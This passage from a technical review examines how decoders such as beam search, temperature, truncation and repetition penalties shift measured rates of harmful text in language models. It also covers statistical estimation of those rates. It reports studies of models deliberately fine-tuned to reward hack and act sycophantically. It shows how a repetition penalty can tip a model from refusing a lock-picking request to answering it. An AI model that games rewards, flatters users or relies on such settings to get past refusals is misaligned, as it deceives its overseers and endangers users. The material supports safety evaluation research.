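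The text that beam search returned was often rare too. It was among the 1,000 samples for 44% to 49% of test sentences in English and German, and for 5% to 8% in Sinhala and Nepali, where the models had much less training data. The models spread probability over a great many translations. Together, the different translations among the 1,000 samples held only 7% to 9% of the probability for English and German, and less than 1% for the other languages.

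Eikema and Aziz also compared the lengths, word frequencies and word order of the translations with those of human ones. Plain samples usually came close to the human values, while beam search differed more and tended to produce shorter texts. But individual samples were worse translations. On the test sentences, they averaged 22.4 on METEOR, another score for similarity to a human translation, against 28.6 for beam search. Plain sampling is therefore better for finding out what the model has learned, although beam search is better for producing one good translation.

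Eikema and Aziz recommend a third method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws 30 samples and returns the one that most resembles the others on average. It scored 28.8, about the same as beam search. It cannot replace plain sampling for measuring a continuation rate, because it returns one text per prompt and would probably select the kind of text most common among the samples too often.

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the mode is inadequate, but examines what causes bad modes. The cause matters less for continuation rates, because even a good text with a tiny share of the probability is little evidence of what the other continuations are like.

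### Gendered pronouns in translation

Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, measured how often a model translating German into English wrote "she" or "her" where the human translator had. The model matched 35% of the uses of "she" and 33% of the uses of "her" with sampling, but 4% and 2% with beam search. Beam search also replaced these words with male pronouns more often than sampling did, and it never replaced a male pronoun with a female one.

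These figures exaggerate the effect of the decoder, because the two models were trained differently. Roberts and colleagues stopped training the beam-search model after a third of one pass through the data so that both systems would have the same BLEU score, 16.2. At that point, the model may not yet have learned when to write "she".

In fully trained translation models, beam search and low temperatures shifted pronouns toward whichever gender was more common in the training data. This produced more male pronouns in translations from German and French into English, and more uses of "sie" in translations into German. "Sie" was counted as female, although it can mean "she", "they" or "you". The German result is therefore better evidence about common words than about gender, but it fits the explanation that search favours the more frequent option.

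Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (*First the Worst*, 2021) improved gender translation without retraining the model. They made beam search keep candidates with different grammatical genders, then chose among them using clues in the source sentence. Accuracy on WinoMT, a test of gender in translation, rose strongly for three language pairs. The model must already have given the correct forms some probability, but ordinary beam search had not selected them.

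Plain sampling can also differ from human writing. *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024) found that beam search produced less varied sentence structures than human translators did, while plain sampling produced more varied ones. In this case, the model's own distribution was too varied, and beam search reduced the variety to below the human level.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole texts

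Search favours continuations that are probable as a whole, while a low temperature favours tokens that are probable at each step. The two methods can move a continuation rate in opposite directions.

Suppose a text consists of a first token and an ending. Texts of class A begin with a token of probability 0.6, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, so each text has a probability of 0.06. Class B has only one text, which begins with a token of probability 0.4 and has only one possible ending, so its probability is 0.4. The model's own rate for class A is 60%.

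At temperature 0.5, the first token of class A has a probability of $0.36/(0.36+0.16)$, or 69%. The ten endings remain equally likely, so the rate for class A is also 69%.

Squaring the probability of each whole text gives the ten texts of class A a weight of $0.06^2=0.0036$ each, or 0.036 in total, and gives the one text of class B a weight of 0.16. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the rate for class A is $0.036/0.196$, or about 18%.

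| Decoder | Share of class A |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling (the model's own rate) | 60% |
| Temperature 0.5 for each token | 69% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% |
| Squared probabilities of whole texts | 18% |
| Likeliest of three plain samples | 22% |
| Beam search, width 2 | 0% |

Greedy decoding is beam search with a width of 1, so increasing the width to 2 changes the rate from 100% to 0%. If class A were harmful, an experimenter who used greedy decoding and one who used beam search would report opposite results for the same model.

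The difference comes from the rescaling. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof. Let $\alpha=1/T$, so that temperature 0.5 corresponds to $\alpha=2$. Token-by-token sharpening gives a text $y$ the probability

$$P_{\text{token}}(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\prod_t Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_v P(v\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})^{\alpha}$$

while whole-text sharpening divides $P(y\mid x)^{\alpha}$ by a single constant for all texts. The two agree only if the product of the $Z_t$ is the same for every text. In the example, $Z_2$ is $10\times0.1^2=0.1$ after the first token of class A and 1 after that of class B. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies the weight of class A by ten, which makes up for its probability being spread over ten endings.

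*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a general pattern in which whole-text sharpening favours tokens that lead to a few likely continuations, while a low temperature favours tokens that lead to many unlikely ones.

Zenn and Geiping derive a formula for how whole-text sharpening changes the average of any feature of a text. Applied to membership in a class $C$ with rate $R_C$, it becomes

$$\frac{dR_C}{d\alpha}=R_C(1-R_C)\left(\overline{\log P}_{C}-\overline{\log P}_{\text{not }C}\right)$$

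where the bars denote averages over texts inside and outside the class, weighted by their current probabilities. The rate rises when texts in the class have a higher average log-probability than the others. The rule for cooling a single token has the same form, but uses the log-probabilities of tokens. In the example, the first token of class A is more probable than that of class B, while its complete texts are less probable.

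#### Truncation with one rescaling

*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* also tested Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters using truncation with a single rescaling, which keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining texts. Nobody can do this exactly, so the researchers approximated it by drawing 500 texts with an ordinary truncating decoder and accepting or rejecting each in turn by a rule that corrects for that decoder's repeated rescaling.

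Text generated with a single rescaling was less like human writing than text generated with ordinary rescaling. For the largest model with nucleus sampling at $p=0.9$, the MAUVE score was 0.11 with a single rescaling and 0.51 with ordinary rescaling. The singly rescaled texts were also shorter and more repetitive.

Truncation removes a larger share of the probability of long texts than of short ones. If it keeps 90% of the probability at every step, about 35% survives for ten-token texts, compared with only 0.003% for hundred-token texts. Rescaling all the surviving texts once preserves the ratios between them but leaves this imbalance in place, so short texts dominate. Ordinary decoding rescales at every step, which restores the probability removed there and keeps the shares of short and long texts unchanged. A single rescaling can therefore distort the rate of a class more than ordinary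 decoding does if the class consists mainly of long texts.

*Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) names the effect of step-by-step rescaling "local normalization distortion" and develops a mathematical theory of common decoders. *TempTest* is a method for detecting machine-written text from traces of this distortion, and it can be used without knowing which model wrote the text.

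### When choosing the highest score raises a rate

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove a general condition for methods that draw several samples and keep the highest-scoring one. The score can be a log-probability, a grade from another model or any other number.

For a fixed prompt, let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a sample with score $s$ is misaligned. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the highest-scoring of $k$ independent samples is misaligned at least as often as a single sample, and increasing $k$ never lowers that rate. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, the reverse holds.

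The proof compares the highest of $k$ scores with a single score. If one score has probability $F(s)$ of being at most $s$, all $k$ scores are at most $s$ with probability $F(s)^k$, which is never larger than $F(s)$. Selection therefore shifts the scores upward. The misalignment rate after selection is the average of $\eta$ over these higher scores, so it rises if $\eta$ increases with the score, falls if $\eta$ decreases, and stays the same if $\eta$ is flat. If $\eta$ rises over some scores and falls over others, the theorem does not determine how the rate changes.

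The two-class example meets the condition when the score is log-probability. If class B is misaligned, a misaligned text is always more probable than an aligned one, so keeping the most probable of three samples raises the misalignment rate from 40% to 78%. If class A is misaligned instead, the rate falls from 60% to 22%.

In longer texts, a total score and an average score per token can rank answers differently. If refusals are short and harmful answers are long, keeping the sample with the highest total could lower the rate of harmful answers, while keeping the one with the highest average could raise it.

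#### Tests on models trained to misbehave

Africa and Mani tested selection as part of consistency training, in which a model learns from its own answers after they have been selected for agreement or confidence. They first fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways: reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded), sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem), emergent misalignment, or relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

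In the version that used log-probability, each model wrote three answers per prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. They then fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers and measured its misbehaviour again. For comparison, they fine-tuned models on a single greedy answer per prompt, without any selection. These are the average changes in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points:

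| Misbehaviour | Likeliest of three answers | One greedy answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +4.2 | −0.7 |
| Reward hacking | −2.8 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Misleading pattern | +2.2 | +1.2 |

The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points for sycophancy and 13 for reward hacking in the first column. Sycophancy fell in only 4 of 27 runs with log-probability selection, so its rise is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear whether selection caused the rise, because the difference from greedy answers was 6.7 points (p = 0.06) in the runs that can be paired directly, and the two methods also used different temperatures.

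Other evidence suggests that selection explains few of the changes. Africa and Mani varied the number of answers for a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on reward hacking. Using one answer, with no selection, lowered the rate by 17.1 points. Choosing among four lowered it by 19.5 points, and choosing among sixteen by only 9.8. Under the theorem, the effect should change steadily with the number of answers. Most of the improvement apparently came from training the model on its own answers, whichever ones the procedure chose.

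The researchers also sorted answers into ten groups by score and found that the misbehaviour rate usually varied by less than ten points between groups. If the rate rose steadily by ten points from the lowest scores to the highest, keeping the highest-scoring of three answers would raise it by only about 2.5 points, because that answer lies on average three quarters of the way up the ranking, compared with halfway for a single answer.

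An 8B chat model trained on reward hacking was an exception because its highest-scoring answers contained less misbehaviour. Africa and Mani describe this as a positive slope that fits amplification. But their plot puts the highest scores first, so their theorem implies that selecting high-scoring answers should lower the rate of misbehaviour.

These experiments do not directly test how a decoder affects a base model. The reported rates come from models after another round of training, not from the selected answers. The candidate answers were sampled at temperature 0.7 and $p=0.9$, so even a direct comparison would have used the rate at those settings as its baseline instead of the model's own rate. The researchers had also trained the models to misbehave, so the link between probability and misbehaviour may be different in an ordinary base model.

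Zenn and Geiping compared repeated answers to the same question from base and chat models, and found no consistent relationship between an answer's probability and its correctness. Whether more probable continuations are more harmful may depend on the prompt, since adding beams made GPT-2's continuations of toxic prompts more toxic. An experimenter could measure this by drawing 100 plain samples per prompt, having a judge label them, and comparing the log-probabilities of the harmful and harmless ones. The same labelled samples could be used to estimate, without generating more text, how often the most probable of a small number of samples is harmful.

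## Repetition loops and repetition penalties

Greedy decoding, beam search and low-temperature sampling all favor high-probability text, which often ends in a loop, with the model repeating a phrase until it reaches the length limit. These loops can change a continuation rate, and so can the penalties that developers use to prevent them.

### Why a repeated phrase continues

Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it repeats. This held for nearly all the phrases they tried, whatever their length, including randomly sampled ones. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found that looping correlates strongly with repetition in the training data. Models looped much less when the researchers kept them from attending to some of the repeated words during training.

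Once the next token of the phrase is the most probable one at every position, greedy decoding can't leave the loop. Random sampling can, and Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, show how to compute the chance that it doesn't. Let $Q_j$ be the product of the decoder's probabilities for all the tokens in the $j$-th further copy of the phrase. Then

$$\Pr(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies})=\prod_{j=1}^{m}Q_j$$

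Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token phrase and gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.95. Under plain sampling, the probability of completing the next copy is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, and the probability of completing the next ten copies is 0.6%. Temperature 0.5 raises the ten-copy figure to at least 76%. Nucleus sampling with $p=0.9$ raises it to 100%, because the phrase's next token alone fills the nucleus. The true figures for plain sampling and temperature 0.5 would be higher, since the token probabilities keep rising as the phrase repeats.

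Chen and Wang tested this on eleven instruction-tuned models by repeating sentences and other short texts up to 200 times. With $p=0.9$, the decoder had only one token to choose from at every position in the last ten repetitions for between 71% and 100% of the texts, depending on the model, compared with none of the texts under plain sampling.

### How often models loop

In the classic demonstration of looping, Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as looping if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times.

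| Source of text | Share ending in a loop |
|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |

The figures for human writers and plain sampling correspond to about 14 and 11 texts in 5,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So at this length, the decoder causes almost all the loops in greedy text.

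Recent measurements come from instruction-tuned models and show that loops depend on the task and the output length. With the developers' recommended settings and a limit of 3,000 tokens, Chen and Wang found no loops in Qwen3-4B's answers to prose-writing prompts, but found them in 7% of Llama-3.1-8B's. For structured output such as tables and lists, loops occurred in 21% of Qwen3-4B's answers and 16% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues found in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) that loops are rarer in larger models but still occur in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

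Roush and colleagues forced ten models to write 16,000 tokens at temperature 1. Nucleus sampling and four other truncation rules ended in a loop in 95% to 100% of cases, about as often as greedy decoding. Plain sampling did so in 41%, so at such lengths some loops come from the model's own distribution. In six newer models, the truncation rules looped in 56% to 81% of cases. Much of the looping came from forcing the models to continue. When they could end a text and were then asked to continue, nucleus sampling looped in 50% of cases instead of 95%. Experiments that ignore the end-of-text token to make every continuation equally long force a base model to continue in the same way.

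### What a loop does to a continuation rate

A looping text is mostly one repeated phrase, so the judge's verdict depends on that phrase. Suppose every text has twenty sentences, and each new sentence has a 5% chance of being harmful. Without loops, 64% of texts contain at least one harmful sentence, but almost none are mostly harmful. If each text instead repeats its third sentence to the end, only 14% contain a harmful sentence, but 5% are mostly harmful. Looping therefore lowers the measured rate of harm when a judge looks for any harmful sentence, and raises it when a judge or classifier responds to the text as a whole. The same is true of kind sentences.

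Some judges can't label looping texts, and an experimenter may drop those texts. Suppose that 74% of greedy texts loop, and that 30% of the looping texts and 10% of the others contain a threat. The measured rate of threats is 25% if the judge labels every text correctly, 10% if the experimenter drops the looping texts, and 3% if the judge labels every looping text as harmless nonsense.

Reporting loops as a separate class avoids this. To find loops, *LZ Penalty* (2025) combined a search for any string repeated at least 20 times with a GPT-4o judge told to ignore text that was merely repetitive. A setting described in vLLM's *sampling params* documentation ends a text early once a pattern has repeated a chosen number of times. This saves computing time but makes looping texts shorter than the others, which can affect their scores.

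### The formulas and the software

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, introduced the most common penalty along with the CTRL model. They wanted to stay close to greedy decoding without its loops, so they divided the score of every token already in the generated text by a number $\theta$:

$$P(v)\propto\exp\left(\frac{z_v}{T\,I_v}\right),\qquad I_v=\begin{cases}\theta & \text{if } v \text{ has appeared}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

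They recommended greedy decoding with $\theta$ of about 1.2. The formula has a flaw. Dividing a negative score by 1.2 moves it closer to zero, which makes the repeated token more probable. According to Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, a user reported this to Hugging Face in 2019. Current software uses a corrected rule:

$$z'_v=\begin{cases}z_v/\theta & \text{if } z_v\ge 0\\ \theta z_v & \text{if } z_v<0\end{cases}$$

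Hollows found this rule in Hugging Face's Transformers, vLLM, llama.cpp and twelve other programs. One of them, Ollama, applies it by default with $\theta=1.1$.

Presence and frequency penalties subtract from the score instead. If token $v$ has already occurred $c_v$ times, then

$$z'_v=z_v-\beta\,\mathbf{1}[c_v>0]-\alpha\,c_v$$

where $\beta$ is the presence penalty and $\alpha$ the frequency penalty. The first is the same however often the token has occurred, while the second grows with every use.

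Programs differ in which tokens they count when applying penalties. In vLLM, the repetition penalty counts both the prompt and the generated text, while the presence and frequency penalties count only the generated text. The repetition penalty in Transformers also counts the prompt by default. A code change, Hugging Face's *Allow Exclusion of Input IDs from RepetitionPenaltyLogitsProcessor*, lets users exclude the prompt, but not through the standard generation function. By default, llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens.

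Penalties can also apply to a run labelled "greedy". At temperature 0, vLLM turns off top-k, nucleus sampling and a similar truncation rule, but leaves any penalties on.

#### One setting, different strengths

Adding the same number to every score leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but it can change the penalty under the corrected rule by turning negative scores positive. Hollows found that 17% of already used tokens had positive scores in the smallest GPT-2, compared with 88% in Pythia 2.8B. A penalty of 1.2 therefore works differently in the two models.

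To measure the effect, Hollows ran five models with greedy decoding and a penalty of $\theta=1.3$, once with 5 added to every score and once with 5 subtracted. The two runs would have been identical without the penalty, but 58% to 96% of their tokens differed. Most of these differences followed from an early one, since two texts rarely agree again after they diverge. With subtractive penalties, the two runs were identical.

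In the Transformers library, the penalty's strength also depends on the decoding method. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* explains that score adjustments act on log-probabilities in beam search and usually on raw scores otherwise. Log-probabilities are never positive, so in beam search the penalty always multiplies a repeated token's log-probability by $\theta$, which is the same as raising its probability to the power $\theta$ before rescaling.

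### A refusal and an insult

Suppose a prompt contains the request "How do I pick this lock?", and the model can begin its reply with either "I", which leads to a refusal, or "First", which leads to instructions. If "I" has a score of 6 and "First" a score of 5.5, the model has a 62% chance of refusing and a 38% chance of giving harmful instructions. A repetition penalty of 1.2 that counts the prompt lowers the score of "I" to 5, because "I" appears in the request, and the chance of harmful instructions rises to 62%.

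Suppose another prompt already contains an insult. The next word is either the same insult, with a score of 6, or a harmless new word, with a score of 5.5. This time the same penalty lowers the harmful rate from 62% to 38%.

The table also includes a version in which all scores are 10 lower, which leaves the model's own rates unchanged:

| Decoder | Harmful rate, lock request | Harmful rate, insult prompt |
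|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 38% | 62% |
| Penalty 1.2, scores 6 and 5.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Penalty 1.2, scores −4 and −4.5 | 57% | 43% |
| Original CTRL formula, scores −4 and −4.5 | 24% | 76% |
| Presence or frequency penalty on generated text only | 38% | 62% |

With greedy decoding, the corrected penalty moves the harmful rate from 0% to 100% on the first prompt and from 100% to 0% on the second. An experimenter who averaged the two prompts would find a harmful rate of 50% in every row and might conclude that the penalty has no effect.

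Penalties that count only generated text don't affect this first word, but they can affect later ones. A presence penalty of 1 makes a second insult less likely after the first. It also penalizes the second "I" in "I'm sorry, but I", although the refusal has already begun by then.

### Why no temperature gives the same text

In the example, the penalty makes the less probable word the more probable one, which no temperature can do.

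Even when a repetition penalty is too weak to change the ranking of tokens, no temperature has the same effect. Suppose one token is repeated and two new tokens have unequal probabilities. The penalty leaves the ratio between the two new tokens unchanged. Only a temperature of 1 does the same, but it also leaves the repeated token's probability unchanged, while the penalty lowers it.

The penalty also changes as the text grows, because each new token becomes subject to it and a frequency penalty increases with each further use. The same sentence can therefore have a different chance of being sampled early in a text than late, even if the model gives it the same probability at both points. Plain samples of 200 tokens from GPT-2 looped no more often than human text, so there is little reason to accept this distortion at that length.

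### What experiments have shown

Published experiments that vary a repetition penalty and measure toxicity, social bias or refusals in a base model are hard to find, and there may be none. The lock and insult prompts illustrate a mechanism, but how much it changes real continuation rates is unknown.

Most of the evidence concerns loops and task accuracy. In three instruction-tuned models, Weidmann and colleagues measured how often a new token extended an exact repeat of at least four tokens. This happened at 12.4% of steps without a penalty, 11.2% with a presence penalty, 9.7% with a frequency penalty and 8.3% with a repetition penalty. Chen and Wang found that with a presence penalty of 1 and $p=0.9$, ten of their eleven models still could not escape the loop in 77% to 100% of repeated texts. A frequency penalty that counted the whole text always made escape possible, because it grows with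 each copy. A penalty can therefore distort ordinary text and still fail to prevent loops.

Penalties also suppress repetition that a text needs. When Hollows had a code model write JSON, which requires repeated brackets and quotation marks, a penalty of $\theta=1.3$ cut the share of valid output from 97% to 23%. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the penalty from 0.8 to 1.2 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model did best on school mathematics problems at 0.9, which favours repeated tokens. Song and colleagues point out that solutions have to reuse numbers from the question. Penalties could also suppress refusals that reuse words from the request, but neither study tested refusals.

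*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) measured both toxicity and a form of repetition in GPT-2, but it compared beam search with nucleus sampling instead of varying a repetition penalty. Beam search produced less toxic text than the dataset contained, whereas Xu and colleagues had found that beam search made GPT-2's continuations of toxic prompts more toxic. A decoder that encourages repetition therefore doesn't always raise toxicity.

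A direct test could give one base model toxic openings, mild openings and harmful requests. The experimenter would draw equal numbers of samples at temperature 1 without truncation under three settings: no repetition penalty, a penalty of 1.2 on generated text only, and the same penalty on both the prompt and generated text. If the mechanism matters in practice, extending the penalty to the prompt should lower toxicity mainly on the toxic openings and lower the refusal rate mainly on requests that contain the words the model usually uses to refuse.

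## Estimating the rate the model itself assigns

Many of the experiments so far do not include a base model's rate under plain sampling. An experimenter who can run the model can usually estimate that rate directly. Samples from another decoder can sometimes be corrected afterwards, and very rare continuations need special methods.

### Drawing plain samples

The experimenter should explicitly set temperature and top-p to 1, and switch off top-k and all penalties. Garcés Arias and colleagues acknowledge that most of their generated texts inherited library defaults, so the truncation could be stricter than the setting they chose. The experimenter can check for hidden truncation by counting the sampled tokens that fall outside the model's fifty most likely. On human-written text, such tokens hold about 8% of the probability, so a thousand sampled tokens should normally include dozens of them.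 If there are none, a hidden top-k setting is the likely cause.

The number of draws depends on how rare the behaviour is. If a prompt leads to harmful text with probability $r$, then $n$ draws contain no harmful text with probability $(1-r)^n$. With 25 draws, the number used in RealToxicityPrompts, an experimenter would miss a 1% behaviour about 78% of the time. Setting the same expression equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate when no harmful text has appeared:

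$$r_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

No events in 100 draws therefore leaves an upper bound of about 3%.

| True rate | Chance that 25 draws miss it | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it | Draws for a standard error of a fifth of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 29 | 225 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 | 2,475 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 | 24,975 |

When only a few harmful texts appear, the interval should be lopsided. The Wilson interval suits small counts. For ten harmful texts in 10,000 draws, an estimated rate of 0.1%, it runs from 0.05% to 0.18%.

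### Prompts as clusters

Draws from the same prompt are not independent evidence about prompts in general. Miller splits the variance of an average into two parts. For $n$ prompts with rates $r_i$ and $K$ draws each, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(r_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[r_i(1-r_i)]}{K}\right)$$

The first term comes from differences between prompts and the second from chance within each prompt. Extra draws per prompt reduce only the second. In Miller's example, where the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one draw to four halves the total variance, and no number of draws can cut it by more than two thirds.

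Suppose a fifth of all prompts produce harmful text half the time and the rest never do. The average rate is 10%. With 100 prompts and 25 draws each, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, but an experimenter who treated the 2,500 texts as independent would report 0.6 points. Drawing one text from each of 2,500 prompts would actually reduce the standard error to 0.6 points, but wouldn't reveal that all the harmful text comes from a fifth of the prompts.

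The standard error can be computed from the average of each prompt's draws. La Rosa instead used a bootstrap that resampled test questions and kept all the answers to a question together. If prompts come in related groups, such as several versions of one story opening, the group is the cluster. Miller found that clustered standard errors were about three times the naive ones on a reading test with many questions per passage. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes clustered errors for the same reason. With few prompts, even clustered errors can be too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. In its tests on simulated clustered data, a Bayesian model of the clusters did better.

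An experimenter who wants to describe only the prompts tested can drop the first term, which lowers the standard error in the example to 0.45 points. Whether the estimate covers only those prompts or a larger collection matters most when no harmful text appears. Finding none in 100 draws from each of 50 prompts puts the average rate on those prompts below about 0.06%. But if the 50 prompts are a random sample from a larger collection, nearly 6% of that collection could produce harmful text every time, and there would still be a 5% chance that the sample included none of those prompts.

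### Reweighting samples from another decoder

Sometimes only samples from another decoder exist. Let $p(y)$ be the model's probability for a text and $q(y)$ the decoder's. The model's own rate for a class $C$ can be written as an average over the decoder's texts:

$$R_C=\sum_{y\in C}p(y)=\sum_{y\in C}q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[w(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y\in C]\big],\qquad w(y)=\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

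Importance sampling counts each sampled text with weight $w(y)$ instead of 1. The estimate is unbiased as long as the decoder can produce every text in the class that the model can produce.

In the sixteen-word example, temperature 0.5 raised the probability of the harmless word from 0.25 to 0.625, so that word gets a weight of 0.4. It halved the probability of each harmful word, so each of those gets a weight of 2. Harmful words made up 37.5% of the samples, and $0.375\times2$ recovers the model's own rate of 75%.

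For every sampled token, the experimenter needs the log-probability from the unmodified model and the log-probability from the decoder's final distribution, after temperature, truncation and penalties. The log-weight of a text is the sum of the differences:

$$\log w(y)=\sum_t\big[\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

A log file may contain only one of these probabilities, and its label may not make clear which. If the experimenter saved the token numbers and all the settings, running each text through the model once recovers both. Saving only the text is riskier because the tokenizer may split it into different tokens from those the model generated. The calculation must include the end-of-text token because the chance of stopping is part of a text's probability.

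#### Why long texts are harder

The weight is a product over tokens, so its spread grows with the length of the text. In the example, the average squared weight is $0.625\times0.4^2+0.375\times2^2=1.6$, so by the usual variance formula, 100 reweighted draws give about as precise an estimate as 62 plain ones. For a text of twenty such words, each drawn independently, the average squared weight is $1.6^{20}$, so it would take about 12,000 reweighted draws to match one plain draw.

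Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the variance often exaggerates the number of draws needed. The number is roughly $e^{D}$, where

$$D=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-weight over texts drawn from the model itself. For one word in the example $D$ is 0.29. Twenty words need about 340 draws, and a hundred words need about four trillion. The growth is still exponential, so reweighting is practical for short texts or for settings close to plain sampling.

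Small samples can also look more precise than they are. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that a few very large weights dominate the variance, and a small sample may contain none of them. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore caution against judging accuracy by the variance of the observed weights. If temperature was the only change, the true average weight is exactly 1. For twenty-word texts the typical weight is about 0.002, so an observed average far below 1 is a sign that the sample is missing the texts with very large weights.

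### The range that truncation leaves

With truncation, the problem is instead that the decoder cannot produce some texts. These have $q(y)=0$, so reweighting can't account for them. For the texts it can produce, the ratio $p/q$ at each step equals the retained probability $Z_t$, so the weight of a text is the product of the $Z_t$. This weight can't exceed 1, and no single text can dominate the average.

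Let $H$ be the average of the weights with harmless texts counted as zero, and let $S$ be the average of all the weights. $H$ estimates the total probability of the harmful texts within the decoder's reach, and $S$ estimates the total probability of all texts within its reach. The texts out of reach have a combined probability of $1-S$, and anywhere from none to all of that could be harmful:

$$H\;\le\;R_C\;\le\;H+1-S$$

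These are the ranges for the sixteen words, whose true harmful rate is 75%:

| Decoder | Decoded harmful rate | H | S | Range for the model's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 37.5% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 72% | 65% | 90% | 65% to 75% |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 44% | 20% | 45% | 20% to 75% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% to 75% |

The model's true rate is at the top of each range because every word these decoders removed was harmful. Importance sampling programs often divide by the sum of the weights, which here would give $H/S$, the harmful share of the reachable texts. This equals the model's own rate only if the unreachable texts are harmful equally often.

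The range widens quickly with length. If a decoder keeps 92% of the probability at each step, as top-k with $k=50$ did on average on human text, $S$ is about 19% for twenty tokens. If 30% of the decoded texts are harmful and all the decoded texts have similar weights, $H$ is about 6%, and the model's own rate could be anywhere from 6% to 87%. For a hundred tokens, $S$ is about 0.02%, and the range is practically 0% to 100%.

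A decoder would have to retain about 99.5% of the probability at every step to keep the range within ten points over twenty tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that over 1,024 tokens, the rates under two truncation rules are certain to agree within ten points only if the rules differ by an average of no more than about 0.01% of the retained probability per step. Every pair they measured differed by more than a hundred times that amount. More truncated samples would locate the ends of the range more exactly, but narrowing the range requires samples that include the tail.

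### Continuations too rare to sample

Reweighting can also save draws when $q$ produces a behaviour more often than $p$. Suppose 0.1% of texts drawn from $p$ are harmful, and $q$ produces each of those texts a hundred times as often. A hundred draws from $q$ would contain about ten harmful texts, each with a weight of 0.01, whereas sampling from $p$ would take about 10,000 draws to find ten.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this method to five chat models. They first drew 10,000 samples at temperature 1 for each of 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request, they gave at least one harmful answer to 74% and 64% of the requests, respectively. These percentages are shares of requests rather than continuation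 rates, but they show how often greedy decoding turns a small probability of a harmful answer into zero.

Angell and colleagues made their estimates by sampling from altered versions of the models in which harmful answers were more common, then weighting each answer to correct for the change. They could mix in the original model's probabilities so that any answer it could generate might still be sampled. They could also have the original model generate the later part of each answer, where every token has a weight of 1. Most estimates from 1,000 reweighted samples agreed with those from 10,000 samples of the original model, though the comparison left out requests for which the original model's estimate was zero.

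They also found that harmless-looking wording changes could shift a request's probability by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about one in a million to 19%. A very precise rate for a single prompt may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for other prompts with the same meaning.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories continued one opening with text that a readability formula rates as very difficult. As a baseline, they drew 4.2 million plain continuations of 100 tokens. They also used a second method, which repeatedly rewrote the end of a text and accepted or rejected each change by a rule that favoured extreme scores, and then corrected for that bias. With about the same number of generated tokens, the second method measured probabilities orders of magnitude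 smaller than plain sampling could. In the far tail, doubling the run could still change an estimate substantially, so those figures are better read as orders of magnitude.

Many of the extreme texts were nonsense, with one syllable repeated dozens of times, and the formula scored the repetition as a very long word. A rare-event estimate for harm could go wrong in the same way if a classifier gives high scores to broken text. The method works best with a graded score, because a judge that returns only "harmful" or "harmless" can't guide the search until it reaches a harmful text.

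#### Rare across prompts

A behaviour can also be rare because few prompts lead to it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a randomly generated prompt makes a given token the model's most probable one. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of English words or computer code. They calculated the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion runs for each combination of model and prompt type, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each method only 65,536 runs to estimate these probabilities.

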